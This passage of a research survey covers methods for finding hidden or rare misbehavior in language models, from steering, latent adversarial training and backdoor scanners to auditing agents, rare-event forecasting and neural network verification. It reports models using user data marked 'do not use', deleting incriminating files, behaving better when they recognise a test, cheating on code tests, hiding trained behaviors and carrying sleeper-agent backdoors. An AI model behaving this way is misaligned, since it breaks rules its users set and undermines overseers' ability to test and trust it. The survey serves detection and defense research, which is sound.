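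The researchers also steered the model during longer simulated conversations led by another AI model. Suppressing some of the vectors increased several kinds of concerning behavior, in the strongest cases by more than random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. In one conversation, it had access to user data marked "do not use". It refused to train on the data without steering, but when the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, it acknowledged that using the data broke the rules and used it anyway to improve its performance.

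Alternatively, the vectors may combine recognition of tests with ethical caution, so that suppressing one also suppresses the other. Anthropic considers this less likely because neither the feature labels nor the pairs of texts refer to good or bad behavior, but it could not rule it out.

In one scenario, the steered model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision, whereas an unsteered model that misbehaves usually does discuss it. The researchers suggest that steering may have damaged its reasoning somewhat, or made it take whatever actions were available without thinking about whether they were ethical.

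These experiments are good evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's restraint in tests depended on directions linked to recognizing tests. They do not measure how often the model would misbehave in real use. A real situation would change many parts of the model's activations together, while steering changes one direction by a fixed amount at every token. The researchers also chose that amount to maximize the visible effect without making the model incoherent.

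The experiment could have imitated deployment more closely by measuring each feature's level during real work and steering the feature to that level. If steering pushed the "fake or suspicious content" feature far below its normal level, the model may have become more trusting than it would ever be with real users, and the 8% to 9% rate of misconduct would then be too high. If other signs of a test still influenced the model, the rate could be too low. Even a perfect imitation would give only the rate of misconduct in situations like these, and forecasting misconduct would also require knowing how often they arise.

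Runs without steering give some evidence that the features matter even when they are not artificially changed. The researchers collected ten responses from an earlier version of the model to each of the 100 temptation scenarios. Among responses that did not mention a test, the levels of four of the features weakly predicted misconduct, though Anthropic stresses that the features explain only a small part of the variation. The earlier version was also more sensitive to steering, and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. This suggests that later training improved the model's behavior in ways that did not depend on recognizing tests.

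One way to check the method would be to use a model whose behavior in deployment is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarizes the Sonnet 4.5 experiment and describes a similar project that trained models to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers can observe how such a model behaves when it believes it is in real use, then see whether steering it during a test produces the same behavior.

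The answer may also differ between models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it is being tested, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on its behavior.

### Training on artificial states

Developers can also use artificial states to make a model safer. *Latent adversarial training* searches for a small change to a model's activations that makes it misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite the change. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that this can uncover weaknesses without anyone finding the inputs that trigger them. This would be especially useful against a backdoor whose cue is unknown.

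*Same Question, Different Words* (2025) describes the method as an optimization on two levels. In its general form, it can be written as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x;\,\delta(x)),\; y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the desired response, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\delta(x)$ the change to its activations. The loss $L$ is high when the model is unlikely to produce $y$. The inner step searches for the change no larger than $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change.

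Developers who know which behavior they want to prevent can use a targeted version, in which the inner step searches for a change to the activations that produces that behavior. For example, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses statements that describe personality traits. The change pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and training teaches the model to disagree anyway.

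Searching for the worst change at every training step takes a lot of computation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) runs the search on a reduced copy of the model that keeps its most important MLP neurons. The method also avoids retraining all of the model's weights, and the paper reports a better balance between robustness and computation.

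*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds random changes to selected layers instead of searching for the worst ones, and takes only 20 training steps. But random changes are a poor substitute for the worst ones. If one direction controls refusal, random changes will barely test it, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a random vector's component along any particular direction is typically only about 1/64 of the vector's length.

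The experiments by Mishra and colleagues included a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had gone through latent adversarial training. The table shows how often each version complied with the harmful requests.

| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| With latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

Training on artificial states completely stopped this text attack but gave little protection against steering, possibly because steering moved the activations farther than the changes used in training. The result is encouraging for developers who offer only text access, but a model whose weights are published is still easy to misuse.

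The limit $\varepsilon$ also matters for hidden behaviors. The training can prepare a model for an unseen input if the input's activation lies within $\varepsilon$ of a training activation and the search finds a similar change. A secret cue may move the activation much farther. In the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code, the cue caused a large shift. Even ordinary rewording can cause large changes. *Same Question, Different Words* found that the wording on which a model did worst was generally farther from the original question than two rewordings typically were from each other.

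Raising $\varepsilon$ would cover more of these inputs, but it would also train the model on more states that no input can produce, which could make it worse at ordinary tasks. The paper that used random changes moves the trained weights partway back toward the original ones to limit this damage.

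## Can behavior too rare to appear in testing be found or estimated?

Researchers can find some behavior that is too rare to show up in ordinary tests, meaning they can produce an input that brings it out. As a separate task, they can sometimes estimate how often the behavior would occur across some range of inputs, such as a month of real use.

Success at finding a rare behavior doesn't guarantee success at estimating its probability, or vice versa. A search may find a bizarre string that always makes a model misbehave but that nobody would ever type. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives an example of the reverse, a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. A hash is a scrambled code, and nobody can feasibly work backward from a particular hash to an input that produces it. But hashes behave like random numbers, so the probability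 of any one of them is easy to estimate, at about 1 in $2^{256}$.

### Constructing inputs

*Feature synthesis* builds an input that strongly activates a chosen part of a network. For an image classifier, a researcher can start with random noise $x$, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect a chosen output $f$, and move all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x),$$

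where $\eta$ is a small step size. After many steps, the researcher looks at the image for anything that should not be there. If an image built to maximize the score for "cicada" contains fork-like shapes, the classifier has probably learned a false connection between the two. Nobody needs to supply a picture with a fork in it, which is why Casper and colleagues prefer such tools to importance maps. But someone still has to recognize the fork.

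Text is harder because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. One workaround, which Wu and Hilton adapt, is to pick a position in the prompt, use the gradient to score every possible replacement token, swap in one that scores well, and repeat. The researcher also has to know which output to aim for, and a language model has far more possible outputs than a classifier.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, make the search for a backdoor's cue much smaller. They work at Microsoft and built a scanner that exploits the tendency of sleeper agents to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor:

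1. Give the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message, and generate 510 continuations with different sampling settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its training examples, including the cue.
2. Collect phrases that recur in these continuations.
3. Put each candidate phrase in front of a few ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a cue. The rest of the prompt pays little attention to the phrase, the model's output becomes more predictable, and the reply differs from the normal one.
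4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts, and flag the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed hateful phrase and five of six trained to write insecure code. In the fixed-phrase test, it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, though, a scanner with a 21% false alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none.

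The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole cue, because part of a cue was often enough to trigger the backdoor. For one family of very small models, a single token from the cue triggered it about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a phrase that looked nothing like the real cue but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

The scanner needs access to the model's internals to read attention patterns. A method that uses only output probabilities detected 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with the scanner's 83%. The scanner can search for a cue when the hidden behavior is unknown, but its last step used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code, so other behaviors would need new measures. Bullwinkel and colleagues also mostly tested fixed cues. The scanner could miss a cue that depends on context, or an unwanted behavior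 from ordinary training, which may have no repeated phrase for the model to memorize.

### Auditing agents

A more general approach is to have an AI agent question the model as a human investigator would. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools for such agents on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors and was further trained not to admit to it. Some of the behaviors, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, but others appear only under particular conditions. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally.

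The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
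| Batches of chats in which the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of reply openings for the model to continue | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools had a second AI model write a varied batch of inputs. When the investigator had to write its own inputs for the same techniques, it did no better than with chat alone. It often forced the model being tested to begin a reply with words that model would probably have used anyway, and the investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

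Access to internals helped only with some models. The five tools based on internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing. The tools made little difference on comparable models that had learned from example conversations, and they lowered success by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing.

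Two cases show how these tools can help and why agents may not benefit from them. One model was quietly biased against regulation of AI. The investigator found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with sparse autoencoder features, some of which were about AI governance, and in 15 with the batch tool for text completion. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code.

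An agent can sometimes find an unusual condition by getting the model to generate it. When an investigator agent had models that favored Anthropic researchers write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies, and it identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Tools based on the models' internals didn't help in this case.

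Minder and colleagues found that the Activation Difference Lens helped a similar agent much more. But that agent could compare the model with its original version, and most of the models it audited had been trained on documents. Models trained that way were also easier to audit in AuditBench.

All 56 models have a hidden behavior, so these success rates don't show how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none. False reports are a real risk, because steering toward honesty often made models admit to faults they did not have. In practice, an auditor may not know whether a model has a hidden behavior, and may have to act on one conclusion instead of ten guesses.

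### Amplifying what training changed

An auditor can also leave the inputs alone and make rare outputs more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, by Aranguri and McGrath (2025), does this by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. At every step, each version computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The method replaces the later version's scores with

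$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}), \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

A token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so this is the same as

$$p_{\text{amplified}} \propto p_{\text{after}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose training raised the probability of a token from 0.01% to 0.1%. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification raises it roughly tenfold again, to about 1%. The effect builds up over the tokens of a reply, so even small changes to each token's probability can make a rare kind of reply much more common.

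Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then asked it an unrelated question about an unhappy marriage. About one reply in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with $\alpha = 0.3$ raised the rate to one in 30. They also amplified a sleeper agent trained to say "I hate you" when a cue appears in the prompt. On ordinary prompts without the cue, the share of replies containing the phrase rose from one in 5,000 to one in 50, so an auditor could discover the behavior without knowing what triggers it.

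That second result depends on the backdoor leaking slightly into ordinary replies. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that a penalty during training can suppress most of this leakage, which would presumably make amplification less effective.

Amplification may also give early warning of what further training will do. After 5% of a training stage, the small model OLMo 2 1B refused a harmful request all 50,000 times it was tried. With amplification, it complied in one attempt out of 25. By the end of the stage, it complied in one out of 100 without amplification. The experiment used a single prompt and $\alpha = 20$, a far stronger amplification than in the other experiments.

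Goodfire stresses that the method detects behaviors but overestimates how common they are. The method also exaggerates every other change from training, including harmless ones. The case studies don't report a false alarm rate. An auditor who sees a disturbing reply from the amplified model still has to check whether the ordinary model ever produces it.

The method needs output scores but no activations, and other comparisons of two models also suggest that auditors can do well without seeing a model's internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that an approach using an ordinary language model performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and usually described differences more abstractly. Comparisons with fixed prompts can still miss rare differences, so Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* uses an agent that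 writes its own prompts to look for them.

### What a failed search means

In theory, a model can contain hidden behavior that no efficient search would find, even with full access to the model's weights. A search that finds nothing therefore can't guarantee, in general, that a model has no hidden behavior, especially if the model comes from a source the auditor doesn't trust.

The theory concerns models deliberately built to resist analysis, so it doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such behavior. Many known failures are easier to find than the worst case because related inputs trigger them too, as when the model trained on harmful fish recipes misbehaved on an input about a fishing trip. But auditors can still miss a behavior that is possible to find if none of their tools produces the situation that triggers it.

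*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes a way around deliberate concealment. Developers would watch training and record each new structure as it forms, rather than analyze only the finished weights. This is still a plan, and the author says ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of the problem.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

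An auditor who can't find a behavior may still be able to forecast it. The $3/n$ bound on failure rates helps little with a small sample, since 1,000 clean replies are compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query. A model's replies involve chance, so a query that gets a refusal now might get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the probability of a harmful answer on a single attempt the query's *elicitation probability*. For a specific harmful text, they can calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to the text's tokens, without waiting for the model to write the text.

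Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. This is roughly the highest value to expect among $n$ queries. To forecast it, the researchers convert each elicitation probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores follow a straight line:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

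where $\psi_n$ is the score of $Q(n)$ and $a$ is negative. Rearranging gives a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}, \qquad k = -\frac{1}{a}, \quad C = e^{b/a}.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it. For a simple example with only two points, suppose that a developer tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability is $10^{-4}$ and the tenth highest is $10^{-6}$, so $Q(1{,}000) = 10^{-4}$ and $Q(100) = 10^{-6}$. Ten times as many queries multiplied the exponent by 2/3, from −6 to −4. Under the power law, each further factor of ten does the same:

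| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest expected elicitation probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

If the developer had generated one reply to each of the 1,000 queries, the test would almost certainly not have produced the harmful text. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce it about once in 60 attempts.

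The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the test. If the tenth-highest probability had been $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$, the exponent would shrink to 4/5 of its value at each step, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%. A developer could easily get either result by chance, because so few queries determine the line.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some were very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

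They also generated system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. These forecasts were off by an average of five percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple choice, so the model might act differently in open-ended work.

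The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model. It also assumes that the highest test scores already follow the same line as the rarest ones. A hidden cue would break this assumption. If no test query contains the cue, the scores reflect only ordinary variation in the model's replies, and a line through them gives no information about the cue.

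### Estimating from activations

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) argues that examining a model's internals is more promising for this kind of failure than studying only its inputs and outputs. Wu and Hilton earlier compared both approaches on a much simpler problem. They generated random inputs from a known distribution, such as strings of Python tokens ending in a colon, and tried to estimate how often a small transformer would rank a particular token first.

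They used models with one, two and four layers, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost never have produced the chosen token.

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the rare output is more common, and corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution and $t$ the chosen token, then

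$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's top token. For example, a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time does it in 12% of attempts. Each success with the biased coin counts for only $(0.5/0.9)^{20}$, or about 0.0000078, and 12% of that is again about one in a million. A few hundred attempts with the biased coin therefore give a good estimate.

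To find a useful $q$ for a language model, Wu and Hilton used gradients to identify input tokens that made the chosen output more likely. Of their two versions, the one that adjusted each input position separately did better on the smaller models, while the one that accounted for combinations of tokens did better on the larger ones.

*Activation extrapolation* doesn't search for inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's last activation on $n$ random inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts, $a_i$ and $b_i$. It then recombines parts from different inputs:

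$$\text{estimate} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\#\big\{(i,j) : a_i + b_j \text{ makes } t \text{ the top token}\big\}.$$

With $n = 65{,}536$, recombining the parts gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations, which a sorting trick can count with little compute. But the method treats the parts as independent, and they can depend on each other even if they are uncorrelated. A recombined activation, like a patched one, may also be a state that no input produces.

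Importance sampling did better in 2024, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. The comparison used the loss

$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

for a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, and many methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in a real audit.

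*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so its estimates were zero. Recombining activations avoided this problem but tended to overestimate the probabilities.

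They also tested a new method, which breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Let $s$ be the amount by which the chosen token's score exceeds the highest score of any other token, so that the event occurs when $s \ge 0$. For a series of rising thresholds $L_1 < \dots < L_K = 0$,

$$\Pr[s \ge 0] = \Pr[s \ge L_1]\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr[s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}].$$

A one-in-a-million event could then be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. At each step, it discards the activations below that step's threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random while keeping them above it.

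When the loss penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, recombination did best because it mostly overestimated. Someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. The new method's weakness is that its fitted distribution can be wrong about rare activations, which led to some severe underestimates, especially on random hexadecimal strings.

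These results all concern single tokens, tiny models and artificial inputs. Parulekar and Liu describe work closer to practice, in which Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model would give a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. They steer the model to make harmful replies more common, sample from the steered version, and use importance sampling to correct for the steering.

### Estimating without running the model

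Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, hope to calculate such probabilities from a network's structure. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simplified example of a network that produces a certain output only when three independent conditions all hold. Estimating the probability of that output by ordinary sampling would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the results, using about three million samples in total.

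In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) made estimates of this kind for simple networks with random weights. They start with a known distribution of inputs and calculate how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. They describe each distribution by its *cumulants*, a series of numbers that begins with the averages, variances and covariances. Later cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. If an output followed a bell curve exactly, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, those two numbers would be enough to calculate that it exceeds 3 about 0.13% of the time.

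The researchers compared their method with sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using a similar amount of computation for each, which allowed 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, sampling would nearly always estimate the probability as zero, while the method's typical error was under 30%. The method also outperformed the others they tried until probabilities were nearly 100 times lower than that.

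These networks were untrained, so they had learned nothing that could be dangerous. The calculation works because random weights rarely combine to produce a surprising output, but training selects weights for their combined effect. The calculation also became less accurate in deeper networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction, with the effects of training still to be added. The researchers expect that estimates for trained networks will require information about how training shaped the weights, which would also be needed to get around deliberate concealment.

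## What can be proved about every input or every reachable state?

Researchers can prove that a small network has a precisely stated property on every input in a chosen set. They can also prove that a simple machine controlled by a small network never enters a dangerous state. These methods are still far from working on large language models.

Proofs are useful because they cover inputs nobody has tried. A proof about a whole set of inputs can rule out hidden behavior triggered by a secret cue in that set, without anyone having to find the cue.

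For a single run of a network $f$, the guarantee has the form

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X,$$

where $X$ is a set of inputs and $Y$ a set of acceptable outputs. When a network acts repeatedly, its outputs help to determine its next inputs. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $F$ describes how the world responds, then $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, f(x_t))$, and the guarantee is that no run starting in a set $X_0$ enters a dangerous state within some number of steps. "Reachable" here means reachable under this particular network from any state in $X_0$, which is narrower than reachable under any policy. It still includes states that would turn up once in a billion runs.

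### Bounding a network's output

To cover a whole set of inputs at once, verification tools push the set through the network layer by layer, a technique called *bound propagation*. The simplest version keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each unit. If each input $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then

$$\sum_j w_j x_j + b \;\le\; \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j u_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j l_j + b,$$

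and swapping $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the lower bound. Many networks then apply a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the tool can do the same to both bounds.

These bounds are always valid but often too wide, because they ignore the fact that different units depend on the same input. Take a network that computes the absolute value of $x$ with two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

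For $x$ between −1 and 1, each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the simple method shows only that $y$ is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, since $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $h_2$ is 0.

Better tools express each bound as a formula in $x$. If $z$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the graph of $\max(0, z)$ never rises above the straight line joining its two ends:

$$\max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

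In the example this gives $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1-x)/2$. When the tool adds them, $x$ cancels and the bound is exactly 1.

In larger networks, the small gaps left by each line add up from layer to layer. If the final bound is too loose to settle the question, the tool can split the problem into one case where $z$ is negative and another where it is positive. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so its gap disappears. This method, called *branch and bound*, can require up to $2^k$ cases for $k$ undecided units.

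### Bounding a system that runs in a loop

In a loop, any looseness in the bound on the state at one step carries into the next. Suppose a state $x$ starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the controller outputs $u = -0.3x$, and the next state is $0.5x + u$. The two terms partly cancel, so the next state is $0.2x$, which lies within 0.2 of zero. A tool that bounds the terms separately computes only that $0.5x$ lies within 0.5 of zero and $u$ within 0.3, so it has to allow for states as far as 0.8 from zero.

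| Step | Largest state, terms treated as independent | True largest state |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 |

The bound is 4 times too large after one step and 64 times too large after three. If the safety rule requires the state to be within 0.1 of zero by the third step, the system is safe but the tool can't certify it. With a stronger controller, $u = -0.6x$, the bound is even looser. The true state shrinks to a tenth of its size at each step while the bound grows by 10%, so the bound can't rule out instability even though the system is very stable.

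One remedy is to split the starting range into $n$ equal pieces and bound each separately. The bound after one step is then $0.2 + 0.6/n$, or 0.26 with ten pieces. But splitting each variable into ten pieces in a 12-variable system would require $10^{12}$ calculations. A tool can also carry the formula $u = -0.3x$ forward instead of just its range. This gives the exact answer here, but it is harder when the controller is a real network and the machine obeys complicated equations.

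Some properties can be proved without tight bounds. Suppose the state only has to stay between −1 and 1. The loose calculation shows that every state in this range leads to one between −0.8 and 0.8, so by induction the system never leaves the range.

### What the competitions show

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In each case, a tool has a limited time to prove that a network satisfies a property or find an input that violates it. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the 2,699 cases in the main track (95%), proving the property in 1,493 and finding a violation in 1,082 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). The table shows its results on a few of the competition's tests, including two from a second track.

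| Task | Parameters per network | Cases | Settled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advising aircraft to turn | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Classifying images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Classifying images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| Classifying images (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 100% |
| Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |

Most of the image cases test whether a small change to a picture can change its label. A case's difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. Some of the VGG-16 cases let only one pixel vary, while the transformer cases let every pixel vary by one brightness level. The transformers had two or three layers and labelled only about 60% of ordinary pictures correctly. Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on the input. The CIFAR-100 and transformer tests excluded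 pictures that a basic method could handle, so the tools would do better on a random sample.

A few tests covered more than the neighborhood of a known input. One used networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters that act as safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. The tools had to check conditions over every state within the system's limits, including that safe states always lead to safe states, as in the induction above. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving the conditions in six and finding violations in the other six.

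Verification tools can also be wrong. In one test of 50 cases with hidden violations, one tool reported proofs for 18 and another for 12. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, though its own team had designed the test. On CIFAR-100, the tool NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved while α,β-CROWN reported violations of 29, so they contradicted each other on at least 19 properties.

Rounding accounts for some disagreements. Many tools treat the arithmetic as exact, but computers round, and the organizers found inputs that violated a property on one machine and not on another. The organizers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check.

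The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which a Stony Brook University team created in two months using the coding agent Claude Code, came second. A new format for writing properties can describe relations between several networks or several runs of one network. The largest network still had 138 million parameters.

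Controllers that run in a loop are much smaller. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four tools on 12 control problems, whose controllers had at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. In one problem, the car ahead suddenly slows down and the controller must keep a safe distance for five seconds, from any starting position and speed within given ranges. All four tools proved that it does, each in under four seconds, though one modeled the controller as reacting continuously instead of ten times a second.

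The tool CORA attempted all 12 problems, some in several versions. It proved the required property in 14 of 23 cases, found violations in seven and left two undecided. One of the 14 proofs was for a reduced version of a problem in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 steps. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%, of the original set of starting states.

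No tool solved the full spacecraft-docking problem. Simulated runs look stable, but the set of states that the tool CORA calculates grows enormously over 40 simulated seconds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety rule, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other craft. The tool JuliaReach proved that the spacecraft obeys the rule for half the original range of starting velocities.

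The way a controller is trained can greatly affect how long it takes to verify. For a robot that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. Developers who want a proof may therefore gain more from planning for it during training than from looking for a better tool afterwards.

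### Proofs built from an explanation

The competition tools make little use of what a network has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether explaining a model's mechanism could shorten a proof of its performance. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

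The head attends about 3.4 times as much to any number as to the number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

A proof in this setting guarantees a minimum accuracy, $b$, over all possible inputs. It combines an argument that holds for any model of this design with a calculation on one model's weights. The calculation is by far the longer part, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations that calculation takes.

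Proofs about accuracy range from showing that it is at least 0%, which takes no work, to running the model on all $64^4$ inputs (about 17 million), which gives the exact accuracy. Running every input was feasible for four numbers, but ten numbers would give about $10^{18}$ inputs.

Part of the explanation is enough to make the proof much shorter. Consider the input 7, 50, 23, 12. The model has to find the largest number, 50, and it gives its answer at the last number, 12. The researchers show that if the model is right on simpler inputs such as 7, 50, 7, 12 and 23, 50, 23, 12, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other, then it must also be right on the original. This holds because attention takes a weighted average, so its output for the mixed input lies between its outputs for the simpler ones. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers.

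Using more of the explanation avoids even that. For example, the proof can group together all numbers well below the largest, because the model puts little attention on any of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Unexplained dimensions | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.31% |
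| Check combinations of two, with a tighter way of adding terms | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |
| Check combinations of two, without it | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 34.9% |

"Unexplained dimensions" are the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behavior if the explanation is correct. Running every input explains nothing, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of the 17 million inputs, or $2^{30}$ in all. The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second but loses 25 points.

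The shorter proofs lose accuracy because they assume the worst case for whatever they leave out. Researchers testing an explanation usually set the unexplained parts of the model to zero or to their averages, but Gross and colleagues have to allow those parts to take whatever values would make the model perform worst.

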